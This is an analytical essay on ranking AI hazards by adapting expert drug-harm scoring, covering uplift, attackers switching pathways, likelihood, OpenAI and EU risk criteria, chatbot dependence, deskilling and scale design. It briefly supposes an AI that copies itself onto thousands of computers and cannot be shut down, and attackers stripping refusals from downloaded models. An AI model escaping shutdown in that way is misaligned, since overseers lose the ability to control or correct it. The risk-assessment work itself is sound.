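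Safeguards matter because a hazard's harm depends on its context. Caulkins and colleagues proposed rating each drug in a particular context, with separate ratings for street heroin and heroin prescribed by a doctor, and for cocaine at $150 a gram and at $50. For AI, if one expert assumed that the model's refusals work and another assumed that the attacker has downloaded a model and stripped the refusals out, they would be scoring different hazards under the same name.

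The baseline makes it possible to score uplift, the harm an AI system makes possible beyond what could be done without it:

$$\text{uplift} = \text{expected harm with the AI} - \text{expected harm without it}$$

Suppose a criminal group manages 5 serious break-ins a year with ordinary tools and 25 with the AI, while a state's hackers increase theirs from 100 to 110. The state ranks far above the criminals by total harm, but the criminals rank first by uplift, because the AI adds 20 break-ins to their total and only 10 to the state's. Someone deciding what to do about AI should care mainly about uplift, since the state's first 100 break-ins would happen anyway.

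Uplift can include causing a familiar kind of harm more cheaply or on a larger scale. OpenAI counts an outcome as "net new" if existing tools could not produce it "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". Ransom attacks on hospitals are older than frontier AI, but a hundred of them in one night by a small gang might well count as net new.

Scores for uplift depend heavily on the baseline. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021 for biological and chemical threats, but with its researchers' productivity in 2024 for AI self-improvement. A fixed date captures everything AI has added since then. A company deciding whether to release a model might prefer to compare it with the best model anyone can already download, because that shows what the release would change. But if every developer did this, each could truthfully report a small uplift while the total grew very large.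 A panel ranking hazards, rather than judging a single release, should probably use a fixed date.

### When attackers switch routes

Scoring pathways one at a time assumes that blocking one would leave the others unchanged. This is often false because attackers can switch to another pathway.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that criminals break into hospitals 60 times a year through fake emails and 30 times through unpatched software. The email pathway has the higher score, so developers focus on it alone and block it completely. If half of the email break-ins move to unpatched software, break-ins through that pathway rise from 30 to 60. The total falls from 90 to 60, so the developers prevented 30 break-ins, half as many as the email pathway's score suggested. The score for unpatched software is also out of date, even though the software hasn't changed.

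The evidence for this comes from drugs. Caulkins and colleagues cite a growing literature on how the price of one drug affects the use of others, and note that the effect can go either way. Making one drug scarce can push people to a substitute, or reduce their use of a second drug that they take with the first. Broman (2025) mentions in *US drug policy does not align with experts' rankings of drug harms* that researchers have partly attributed America's current methamphetamine epidemic to the falling supply of prescription opioids and to fear of fentanyl.

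It is uncertain how far this applies to AI. Some attackers may switch more easily than drug users do, because a thief who wants money isn't attached to a particular technique and can try another company's model within minutes. But a small group trying to make a pathogen may depend on a single source of help, and blocking it could stop them.

The organisers can reduce the problem by grouping pathways that serve the same attacker and the same goal, such as all the ways to extort money from a hospital, and scoring both the group and its members. They can also ask the experts what the attacker would do if a pathway were closed. The answer doesn't affect the pathway's score, but it does affect the estimated benefit of blocking it.

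### Harm per use and total harm

The most damaging objection to the 2010 drug study's totals is that they combine two different quantities. Nine of its 16 criteria concerned harm to the people who take a drug, and seven concerned harm to others. Nutt and colleagues explain that the criteria for users reflect the harm to an individual, while most of the criteria for others indirectly take account of how many people use the drug. They then added everything into one score:

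$$\text{overall harm} = 0.46 \times \text{harm to users} + 0.54 \times \text{harm to others}$$

Caulkins and colleagues argued that the result measures neither the harm of using a drug nor the harm the drug does to society. Their example was tobacco and GHB, a sedative that some people take at parties. Both drugs scored 37 for harm to users. For harm to others, tobacco scored 17 and GHB 2. The formula gives

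$$\text{tobacco: } 0.46 \times 37 + 0.54 \times 17 \approx 26$$

$$\text{GHB: } 0.46 \times 37 + 0.54 \times 2 \approx 18$$

which is close to the published totals of 26 and 19. On a scale where 50 is supposed to mean half as much harm as 100, tobacco therefore did about a third more harm than GHB. Yet Britain had about 8.5 million smokers and only about 50,000 GHB users. There were 170 times as many people using tobacco, but this affected the total only through harm to others.

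The objection looks correct. It undermines the ranking that adds the study's figures for users and for others together, but it doesn't make the separate figures meaningless.

The American panel, whose 17 experts met in July 2024, instead counted the number of people affected as part of the harm to users, so a widely used drug got a higher score. Broman reports that some participants wanted separate criteria for the harm to each person and the number of people harmed. Lawrence Phillips, who ran the meeting and had co-written the 2010 study, told them that earlier panels had considered both factors together. His account is hard to reconcile with the 2010 paper's description of its criteria, or with equal user scores for tobacco and GHB.

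Counting users answers part of the objection, but the participants who asked for separate criteria had a good reason, because nobody can separate the two quantities once an expert has combined them mentally. The American panel also defined drug-specific mortality as the risk of death from a single use, which doesn't depend on how many people use the drug. An expert would have had to ignore either that definition or the instruction to count users.

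The gap between harm per use and total harm can be much wider for AI. Imagine that AI helps criminals extort $50,000 each from 10,000 small firms in a year, for a total of $500 million. Now imagine a 10 per cent chance that someone uses AI to shut down a power grid in the same year, at a cost of $5 billion. The expected loss is again $500 million, but the attack on the grid is 100,000 times as harmful as one attack on a small firm. A panel can keep these apart by asking for three estimates:

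$$\text{expected harm} = \text{attempts} \times \text{chance that each succeeds} \times \text{harm per success}$$

If the experts score a hazard once with the AI and once without it, the difference is the uplift. A national regulator would mostly use the total harm. A company deciding which requests its model should refuse needs to know more about the harm from a single successful misuse.

### Why AI needs a separate score for likelihood

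In 2007 the drug experts gave scores from 0 ("no risk") to 3 ("extreme risk"), and the paper used "risk" and "harm" interchangeably. Nutt and colleagues dropped "risk" in 2010 because people interpret the word in different ways. The British Medical Association, for example, defines it as the probability that something unpleasant will happen. A 3 in 2007 could therefore have meant that a harm was very likely or that it was very bad.

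The 2010 panel could leave likelihood out because people were already taking the drugs. If a drug kills one user in a thousand each year, those deaths are in the statistics, so an expert who scores how far the drug shortens life already accounts for their probability. Many of the worst AI hazards have never happened. Experts can't look up how often attackers use AI to shut down a national power grid, so if they are asked only about harm, they have to assume that the attack succeeds. The ranking would then favour the disasters that would do the most harm, however improbable they are.

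A panel scoring AI hazards should estimate separately how likely an event is within the stated period and how much harm it would do if it happened. Multiplying the two gives the expected harm, but both estimates are worth keeping because hazards with the same expected harm can call for different preparations. For example, a 1 per cent chance of a million deaths has the same expected toll as the certainty of 10,000 deaths. The two estimates also rest on different evidence, and a security tester may know a lot about whether an attack would work but very little about what a long blackout does to a city.

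Saeri and colleagues solved this differently, by asking experts to spread 100 points over five levels of harm. This method includes likelihood without using the word "risk". But if an expert puts 10 points on catastrophe, nobody can tell whether that means a 10 per cent chance of an attack that is bound to be catastrophic, or a certain attack with a 10 per cent chance of becoming catastrophic. Better defences against attack would help in the first case, and better emergency plans in the second.

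### The nine drug parameters applied to AI

Few of the nine parameters from 2007 carry over unchanged. Six of them (all those for physical harm and dependence) mainly concern the person who takes the drug. In a misuse pathway the user is the attacker, whose health has little bearing on how a hazard such as a cyberattack should rank. In the table, "physical harm" therefore means harm to victims.

| 2007 parameter | Closest equivalent for AI | Does it carry over? |
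|---|---|---|
| Acute physical harm | Deaths and injuries from an event | Yes |
| Chronic physical harm | Harm that builds up or lasts for years | Yes, but as a question about duration |
| Intravenous harm | How people get the AI, such as by download or through a monitored service | No; it belongs in the description of the item |
| Intensity of pleasure | What the user or attacker gains | No; it affects how often people try |
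| Psychological dependence | Reliance on AI that persists despite harm | For everyday use, but hardly for attacks |
| Physical dependence | No bodily equivalent | No |
| Intoxication | Accidents while an AI system is acting | Partly |
| Other social harms | Damage to rights, privacy, trust and democracy | Yes, but split into several criteria |
| Health-care costs | Economic losses of all kinds | Yes, but much broader |

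The intravenous parameter does not transfer well to AI. Scoring injection made sense for drugs because it causes harms of its own, such as infections. Downloading a model doesn't itself hurt anybody, but it lets an attacker remove the safeguards, which makes other harms more likely. If the description of a pathway already includes the download, a separate score for access would count it twice.

The pleasure parameter has a similar problem. Pleasure is a reason for taking a drug, and it was included because it leads to repeated use. The equivalent for a criminal is profit, which the 2019 London crime workshop scored. Profit helps a panel estimate the number of attempts, so it should inform the estimate of likelihood and not be added to the harm.

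The 2010 criteria are a better source, especially the seven for harm to others. These were injury, crime, environmental damage, family adversities, international damage, economic cost and damage to the community. Nutt and colleagues also separated "drug-specific" deaths, which come from the substance's own toxicity, from "drug-related" ones, such as road accidents and suicides. An AI panel could similarly separate patients who die because an attack shuts down hospital equipment from people who die later because they no longer trust the hospital enough to go there.

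Some harms that matter a great deal for AI have no counterpart on either list. People can lose control of an AI system, an attack can spread from one country's networks to another's within hours, and some damage can't be undone. Official texts on AI are more useful for these harms than the drug studies are.

### Criteria in OpenAI's and the EU's rules

OpenAI gives a capability its closest attention only if the risk meets five criteria. The risk must be plausible, meaning that someone can describe how frontier AI would lead to the harm. It must also be measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met all five criteria. Nuclear and radiological threats did not, and OpenAI put them on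 a second list for further research.

This version dates from April 2025. OpenAI was reportedly working on a new one in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but doesn't appear to have published it by early December.

The European Union starts from the legal definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) of the AI Act, which covers risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the products built on those models.

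Developers can voluntarily follow the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) adds six characteristics that help make a risk systemic: it grows with the model's capabilities, grows with the model's reach, develops fast, sets off other harms, is hard to reverse, or allows a few people or events to cause disproportionate damage.

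| Question | OpenAI | EU Act and Code |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone describe how it would happen? | Plausible | Not a characteristic |
| Can someone test for it? | Measurable | Not a characteristic |
| How bad is it? | Severe | Significant impact on the EU market |
| Does it come from advanced AI? | Net new | Specific to high-impact capabilities |
| Is it too fast or too lasting to fix? | Instantaneous or irremediable | Fast; hard to reverse |
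| How does it spread? | Not a criterion | Reach, chain reactions, a few actors doing outsized damage |

A scoring panel could not use OpenAI's criteria or the EU's characteristics as they stand. OpenAI leaves a risk off its main list if it fails any one criterion, however high it would score on the others. The EU uses its characteristics to decide whether a risk counts as systemic, without ranking the systemic risks. Developers who follow the Code must judge the likelihood and severity of each risk, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, but they do so to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

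A panel could still reuse most of the material. Experts can score hazards on severity, speed, reversibility and spread. Plausibility is a crude form of likelihood, and "net new" is a crude form of uplift. The panel should leave out measurability, because a hazard is no less harmful when nobody knows how to test for it. It should record how unsure it is instead.

Whether manipulation counts as a serious hazard depends on the gates. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Manipulation probably fails OpenAI's fifth criterion, since false beliefs usually spread gradually and people can correct them. But people who have been persuaded of something may not want to be corrected. The 272 experts put false information among their five most severe risks, and the EU Code requires developers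 to assess harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to comply with such laws, also has a section on harmful manipulation, so the company has two different lists of serious hazards, drawn up under different criteria.

### Testing the list before anyone scores

The organisers can check for completeness by taking the worst pathway they can think of for each capability and seeing whether any criterion covers the harm. Saeri and colleagues used ten areas of harm: physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy. This is a much better starting point for AI than the nine drug parameters. But an AI system that had copied itself onto thousands of computers and couldn't be shut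 down would score close to zero in most of the ten areas if it hadn't yet hurt anyone. Few experts would call such a system harmless, so the list needs a criterion for loss of control.

A panel using the same ten areas could also easily count a harm twice. An attack that burns out a power station's transformer damages infrastructure, destroys property and costs money, so the same damage could score in three areas. The 2010 drug criteria have this fault too, because "economic cost" includes the cost of crime and "crime" is a separate criterion. When the American panel added a criterion for legal consequences, it avoided a similar overlap by removing criminal records and imprisonment from the older criterion for lost income, housing and jobs. A panel can check for overlap by asking whether an item's score on one criterion could change while its score on another stayed the same. If nobody can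 think of a case, the panel should probably merge the two criteria.

A drug's score for legal consequences goes up when the law punishes its users more harshly, so the panel was partly scoring the law it wanted to evaluate. Nutt and colleagues had already written that a model should ideally separate the harms of a drug from the harms of controlling it. Likewise, an AI hazard's score should exclude the harms caused by safeguards, such as a model refusing to answer doctors' harmless questions.

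Finally, experts need evidence to base their scores on. The 2010 team compared some of its scores with outside data. Its scores for drug-specific mortality had a correlation of 0.98 or higher with death statistics for five drugs, and of 0.66 with a measure based on lethal doses for 12 drugs. For many of the criteria, there was no outside data to compare the scores with. AI panels have tests of hacking skill and a growing number of real incidents, but the European Commission's Joint Research Centre describes safety benchmarks for systemic risks as still in development.

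For each criterion, the organisers can write down what an expert would need to see before moving a score from low to high. For "damage to democracy", they might name a cancelled election or a court ruling that a government ignores. If they can't name anything, the criterion is too vague to score and they should rewrite it. Dropping every criterion with thin evidence would repeat the mistake of requiring hazards to be measurable.

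## Scoring dependence

Dependence counted for a third of every drug's score in 2007 and much less in 2010. Its importance for AI is harder to judge. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues ranked overreliance eighth among their top concerns but twentieth by severity. The severity scale covered ten areas of harm, and dependence was not one of them.

Dependence liability is the tendency of a thing to make people keep using it despite harm. Daily use of a chatbot does not by itself show dependence, since many people use one every day simply because it helps them.

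### What the drug panel scored

Nutt and colleagues divided the pleasure of a drug into the rush, which comes at once, and the high, which can last for hours. The faster a drug reaches the brain, the stronger the rush, which is why people inject or smoke drugs. Both routes can take effect within 30 seconds. The same drug taken by mouth generally gives weaker pleasure, though it sometimes lasts longer.

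Physical dependence comes from changes in the body. Users develop tolerance, needing larger and larger doses for the same effect, and may get tremors, diarrhoea, sweating and sleeplessness when they stop. These withdrawal reactions tend to be more extreme with drugs that the body clears quickly. Users keep taking the drug partly out of craving and partly to avoid feeling ill.

Psychological dependence is repeated use without tolerance or direct physical symptoms of withdrawal, but it can still be powerful. People who take benzodiazepines (sedatives such as Valium) can develop withdrawal symptoms if someone persuades them that their dose is falling when it hasn't changed.

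Pleasure is an odd component of a dependence score, because people can enjoy a drug without becoming dependent on it. The panel gave LSD 2.2 for pleasure but only 0.3 for physical dependence, and most users of hallucinogens take them infrequently. Including pleasure put cocaine (2.39) above tobacco (2.21) for dependence, although the population estimates cited in the paper suggest that smoked tobacco is the most addictive of the commonly used drugs. Averaging only psychological and physical dependence gives tobacco 2.2 and cocaine about 2.05. A panel scoring AI hazards should probably leave enjoyment out of its dependence score for the same reason.

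Dependence on AI can mean that a person relies emotionally on a chatbot, that someone loses a skill by delegating it, or that an institution can't work without an AI system. These need separate scores because each can occur without the others. A doctor can lose a skill by delegating it to a tool they find irritating, and a hospital can become unable to function without a system that none of its staff are attached to.

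### Emotional reliance on chatbots

Some of the evidence on emotional reliance is better than what the drug panel had, because AI researchers can randomly assign people to use a chatbot. Drug researchers can test how addictive a substance is only on people who already use drugs.

For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere, made five versions of one model by adjusting its internal activity and randomly assigned one to each participant. The coldest version was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to build a friendship.

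The experiment used a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. In the first conversation, participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But over the month, people with the warmer versions felt about 6 points sadder on average when conversations ended, and their sadness grew faster than that of people with the colder ones. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 per cent did.

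For 23 per cent of participants, wanting rose over the month while liking fell, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign that dependence is forming. That figure includes people who used the colder versions, so warmth explains only part of it. Using a warmer version added about one such person for every 23 people, or one for every 11 if they also talked about emotional subjects instead of politics. Four weeks of ratings showing this pattern are far from enough for a clinical diagnosis. The warmer versions had no detectable effect on participants' emotional or social health.

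*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. Emotional dependence was low, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month more dependent on it and lonelier, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so the trial can't show that longer use caused the dependence. It also had no group without a chatbot.

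The two trials had different results for personal conversations. Kirk and colleagues found that emotional topics increased reliance compared with politics, while Fang and colleagues found slightly less emotional dependence with personal topics than with freely chosen ones. The different comparison groups may explain this, since people in Fang's trial who chose their own topics could choose emotional ones. A panel shouldn't assume that using a chatbot for personal problems creates more dependence than using it for anything else.

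Neither trial gives good evidence of tolerance. The warmer chatbots became less appealing over time, which looks a little like tolerance. But a drug user with tolerance takes more, and Kirk and colleagues kept the conversations short, so participants had little chance to show tolerance by talking longer. Participants in the other trial could talk for as long as they liked, yet their average stayed at about five minutes a day throughout the month. They may have been doing only the minimum that the researchers asked for.

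The best source on severe cases is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used an AI classifier to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. The classifier rated emotional attachment and reliance separately, each as none, mild, moderate or severe. According to The Decoder, severe attachment appeared in about one conversation in 1,200 and severe reliance in about one in 2,500. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 40,000 a day showing severe reliance.

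These rates are for conversations, so the share of people affected could be higher or lower. A single conversation also can't show whether someone has tried to stop. The classifier was within one level of human raters more than 95 per cent of the time, but that is a loose test of agreement when there are only four levels.

### Skills that people lose or never learn

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken an existing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland whose clinics had introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that, in 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of those done before the AI arrived and 22.4 per cent of those done afterwards.

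AI may not be the whole reason, since busier doctors might also miss more. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI came in.

A newer Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

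| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the time of the final test, while the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may therefore be temporary. If so, it is more like a habit of paying less attention than a lost skill.

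In the Norwegian trial, a lasting decline as large as the Polish one looks unlikely among experienced endoscopists, but a smaller one would fit the data. Their odds ratio was 0.93 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), where 1 means no change, compared with about 0.73 for the Polish decline. Among the inexperienced doctors, the final colonoscopies came on average 17 months after the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss.

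Other experiments test whether people who use AI fail to learn in the first place. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, participants did 12 fraction problems, either alone or with OpenAI's GPT-5 available to give the answers. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone did three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent, while the others solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

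Part of the gap came from how the researchers screened participants. They had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants could pass that test by copying from the AI. A second experiment used a pretest instead, and the gap shrank to 71 per cent with AI against 77 per cent without. The difference in skipping was no longer significant. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65 per cent, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, close to the group without AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the randomised one.

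Much of this effect could be missed practice, since the other group had just worked through a dozen similar problems. The experiment therefore doesn't show that AI made anyone forget fractions. It also lasted only about 15 minutes and didn't pay people for correct answers.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) collects longer studies with mixed results. In a trial with about 1,000 high-school students, Bastani and colleagues found that access to GPT-4 improved results in maths practice by 48 per cent but lowered results in a later exam without AI by 17 per cent. Students whose AI tutor gave hints instead of solutions did 127 per cent better in practice, with no detectable loss in the exam. Shen and Tamkin found that software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17 per cent lower on a quiz. But Contractor and Reyes found that access to an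 AI assistant raised 211 participants' unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later.

Fan concludes that the evidence doesn't support a claim about whole populations in either direction. The trials are small, and the large datasets on AI use rarely measure learning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) is a partial exception. It covered millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT came out, and found that students spent less time on maths problems and learned less from them. It wasn't a randomised trial, but it compared problems AI can easily solve with those it can't, and supervised work with unsupervised work.

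A panel should base its scores on what people can do without AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which predictions from people's earlier results with AI overestimated how well they would do alone. People also asked for help more often when it cost less. Price and ease of access therefore probably affect reliance on AI, as they affect drug use.

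Losing a skill isn't always harmful, either. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. The loss matters if the AI might be unavailable or wrong when the skill is needed. AI is wrong often enough to make this a practical concern in medicine. Sánchez cites studies in which people reading medical images became much less accurate when the AI made a mistake.

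### Institutions that cannot work without the system

There seems to be no trial of institutional dependence comparable to the trials of chatbots and learning. The closest work is by Saeri and colleagues, who defined an actor's exposure as how far its people, operations and assets "interact with or are dependent on AI systems". This definition doesn't distinguish a clinic that uses AI for everything but could stop tomorrow from one that couldn't stop, though the two are in very different positions.

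Breast screening shows how a real benefit could lead to such dependence. According to Sánchez, AI support in a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and reduced the work of reading scans by 44 per cent. If a screening service let its number of radiologists fall by the same proportion, going back to the old method would require about 80 per cent more reading time than the remaining staff could provide. The service would depend on AI even if those radiologists were as skilled as before.

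Dependence can get worse over time if junior staff lose the chance to train. Fan describes a concern among economists that firms which automate entry-level tasks also remove the work through which junior staff learn. A firm that did this for ten years might have nobody left who could take over from the AI or notice its mistakes.

An institution can measure its dependence on AI by switching the system off for a day and recording which services stop. It can also count the employees who have done the work without AI in the past year, and find out how long it would take to move to another supplier. Few experts on a general panel will know these things about a hospital or a bank, so the organisers would have to collect this information before the scoring.

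### Proposed signs and anchors

An anchor is a description that tells experts what each score means. The 2007 panel had only the labels "no", "some", "moderate" and "extreme" risk, which are too vague for a kind of harm that few AI experts have studied. No panel has tested the anchors proposed below. The column for emotional reliance is loosely based on the levels used by Sharma and colleagues, but also includes continued use despite harm.

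| | Emotional reliance | Loss of skill | Institutional dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to observe | Distress without access; failed attempts to cut down; neglect of sleep, work or friends | Results on the same task without AI, before and after a period of use | A trial shutdown; staff who can still do the work; time needed to replace the system |
| 0 | The user has other sources of support and hardly notices an outage | No loss, or an improvement | Work continues normally |
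| 1 | The user turns to the chatbot out of habit and misses it, but copes | A measurable loss that a few days of practice would reverse | Work slows, but every essential service continues |
| 2 | The user is distressed without it and neglects other parts of life | A loss that causes serious errors and takes months of retraining | Some essential services stop, and restoring them takes weeks |
| 3 | The user can't get through an ordinary day without it and continues despite serious harm | The person can't do the task safely alone, or never learned to | The institution can't do its main job, and replacing the system would take a year or more |

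The anchors describe a single person or institution, so the organisers also have to say whose dependence they mean. If one user in a thousand reaches level 3 and everyone else is at 0, the average is 0.003, which hides the problem. Asking what share of regular users reaches each level would be better.

The table gives a 3 when a person never learned a skill, but that score is only fair if they needed to learn it. Most drivers can't navigate by the stars, but hardly anyone would give GPS a 3 for that reason. The organisers could solve this by listing the skills that matter before scoring starts.

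### Where the comparison with drugs fails

Taking more of a drug typically leads to more dependence. But in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people were most attached to a moderately warm chatbot and less attached to the warmest one, which seems to have put them off. A panel therefore can't assume that the most human-like chatbot carries the greatest risk.

Unlike heroin, whose chemistry stays the same, a chatbot can also change, because its developer can make it warmer or colder with an update. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by nearly one point a year on a ten-point scale. Of the five versions in the trial, the one that produced the most attachment was closest to the typical recent model. A chatbot's dependence score therefore needs a date and a version number, and should be easier to reduce than a drug's.

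Severe addiction involves continued use despite serious harm. The trials mostly found something milder, in which people keep wanting conversations that do them no measurable good. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the main harm may be that these conversations displace healthier activities. They also point to reports of mental health crises among chatbot users, so a panel should score harm to vulnerable people separately from harm to the general population.

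Dependence on AI can also come with large benefits, as in the Swedish breast screening trial. Caulkins and colleagues criticised the drug scores for leaving out benefits, noting that alcohol is legal partly because people enjoy it. Leaving out benefits would be a bigger mistake for AI. A high dependence score may be a reason to keep backup staff while continuing to use the system.

### Water and arsenic

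Caulkins and colleagues had a more basic objection to adding dependence to other harms, which is that the dangerous drugs are the ones that do harm and also keep people using them. People depend on water but it does no harm, and arsenic is deadly but has no appeal, so neither is much of a drug problem.

The 2007 formula counts dependence toward a substance's harm score even if the substance is otherwise harmless. A substance that scored 3 on all three dependence parameters and 0 on the other six would get 9/9, or 1.0, which puts it above khat and alkyl nitrites.

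A weighted sum is valid only under a condition that decision analysts call mutual preferential independence. If two items have the same scores on some criteria, changing those shared scores must not change which item is worse. Dependence breaks this rule. If two products differ only in how much people depend on them, it hardly matters which one people use when both are harmless, but when both damage the liver, the one that people can't give up is clearly worse.

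Two invented AI products show the difference between adding and multiplying, with harm and dependence each scored from 0 to 3.

| Invented product | Harm | Dependence | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A route planner that drivers can't do without | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A betting-tips chatbot that costs its users some money | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Adding the harm and dependence scores ranks the harmless route planner first. Multiplying them ranks the betting chatbot first, which seems right, but it fails badly for a weapons pathway. An engineered virus that scores 3 for harm and 0 for dependence has a product of 0, the same as the route planner. Arsenic is a minor drug problem because people choose not to take it, but the victims of an attack can't choose whether to be exposed.

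Caulkins and colleagues mention that more complicated models can handle such interactions, though they are harder for experts to use. A simpler solution is to treat dependence as a reason why use continues:

$$\text{harm from everyday use} = \text{users} \times \text{months of use per user} \times \text{harm per month}$$

Dependence increases total harm by making people use a harmful product for longer. If two chatbots do equal harm each month, but people leave one after a month and use the other for a year, the second does twelve times as much harm per user. Longer use of a harmless product adds no harm. The distress people feel when they can't use a chatbot is a separate harm, which a panel can score under mental health.

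The water argument leaves out supply failure, which matters more for AI than for drugs. People don't worry about depending on water because the supply is normally reliable, but a city that loses it is in serious trouble within days. A hospital that depends on a harmless AI system is also in trouble if the system fails. The panel therefore needs to estimate how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do while it lasts. This also suggests why overreliance might rank higher for concern than for severity. Experts may think that it does little damage by itself but would make a cyberattack or a faulty update much worse.

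### When a criterion does not apply

Dependence makes little sense as a harm in a misuse pathway. The victims of a cyberattack aren't using the AI, and the attackers' dependence may help defenders. A gang that can't write malicious software without a particular model has to stop when the developer closes its accounts. Adding points for that dependence would raise the pathway's hazard score even though the dependence makes the pathway easier to block.

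The organisers still have to decide how to treat a criterion that doesn't apply, and their choice can change the ranking a great deal. The 2007 ranking counts alcohol's "NA" for intravenous harm as zero. Leaving it out moves alcohol from fifth place to about third. Tobacco has a 0 on the same criterion, although people don't inject alcohol or tobacco. Leaving out tobacco's 0 as well would lift it from ninth place to sixth, with a mean of 1.85.

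The treatment of "not applicable" scores could reverse a ranking of AI hazards too. Suppose a panel averages scores for deaths, economic loss and dependence. A weapons pathway gets 3, 3 and "not applicable", and a companion chatbot gets 2, 2 and 3. If "not applicable" counts as zero, the weapons pathway averages 2.0 and ranks below the chatbot, which averages 2.33. If the panel leaves dependence out of the pathway's average, the pathway averages 3.0 and ranks first.

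Leaving criteria out is also risky, because a hazard scored 3 on one criterion and "not applicable" on all the others would get the highest possible average. The safest approach is to base the common ranking only on criteria that apply to every item, and to use dependence when estimating the harm from everyday use. Experts should also have separate codes for "no harm", "does not apply" and "don't know", because an empty box could mean any of these and the organisers can't tell which afterwards.

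## Choosing a scale for harms of very different size

The 2007 drug panel scored harm in whole numbers from 0 to 3, and the 2010 panel used points from 0 to 100. Neither scale was designed for a list of hazards that range from wasting a few hours of one person's time to killing more than a million people.

### What an average assumes

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) describes the types of scale that the psychologist S. S. Stevens defined. An ordinal scale puts things in order, but the distances between its points may be unequal or unknown. An A is a better school grade than a B, for example, but nobody can say by how much. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal steps mean equal differences, so it makes sense to add and subtract. A ratio scale, such as weight or number of deaths, also has a true zero, so 50 means half as much as 100.

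The labels from 2007 (no, some, moderate and extreme risk, scored 0 to 3) are ordinal. Averaging the scores makes sense only if the step from "no" to "some" is as large as the step from "moderate" to "extreme". Suppose one drug scores 2 and 2 on two kinds of harm, and another scores 3 and 0. The first drug averages 2 and the second 1.5, so the first ranks higher. But if extreme harm is ten times as bad as some harm, and moderate harm three times as bad, the labels should count as 0, 1, 3 and 10. The first drug then averages 3 and the second 5, so the ranking reverses even though the experts chose the same labels.

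Krisper concludes that arithmetic on ordinal scores has no meaning, but some statisticians think this is too strict. Velleman and Wilkinson object in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that people who apply Stevens's categories as rules ignore old criticisms of them and decades of progress in data analysis. A reasonable compromise is to recalculate the ranking with several plausible spacings between the scores. Heroin would almost certainly stay above khat under all of them, but drugs in the middle of the 2007 ranking might well change places.

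### The spread of scores in the two drug studies

In 2010 the panel gave 100 to the most harmful drug on each criterion and scored the others in proportion, with 0 for no harm. Nutt and colleagues describe this as a ratio scale and asked the experts to score accordingly, but it is hard to know whether people can judge that one drug does exactly half as much damage to family life as another.

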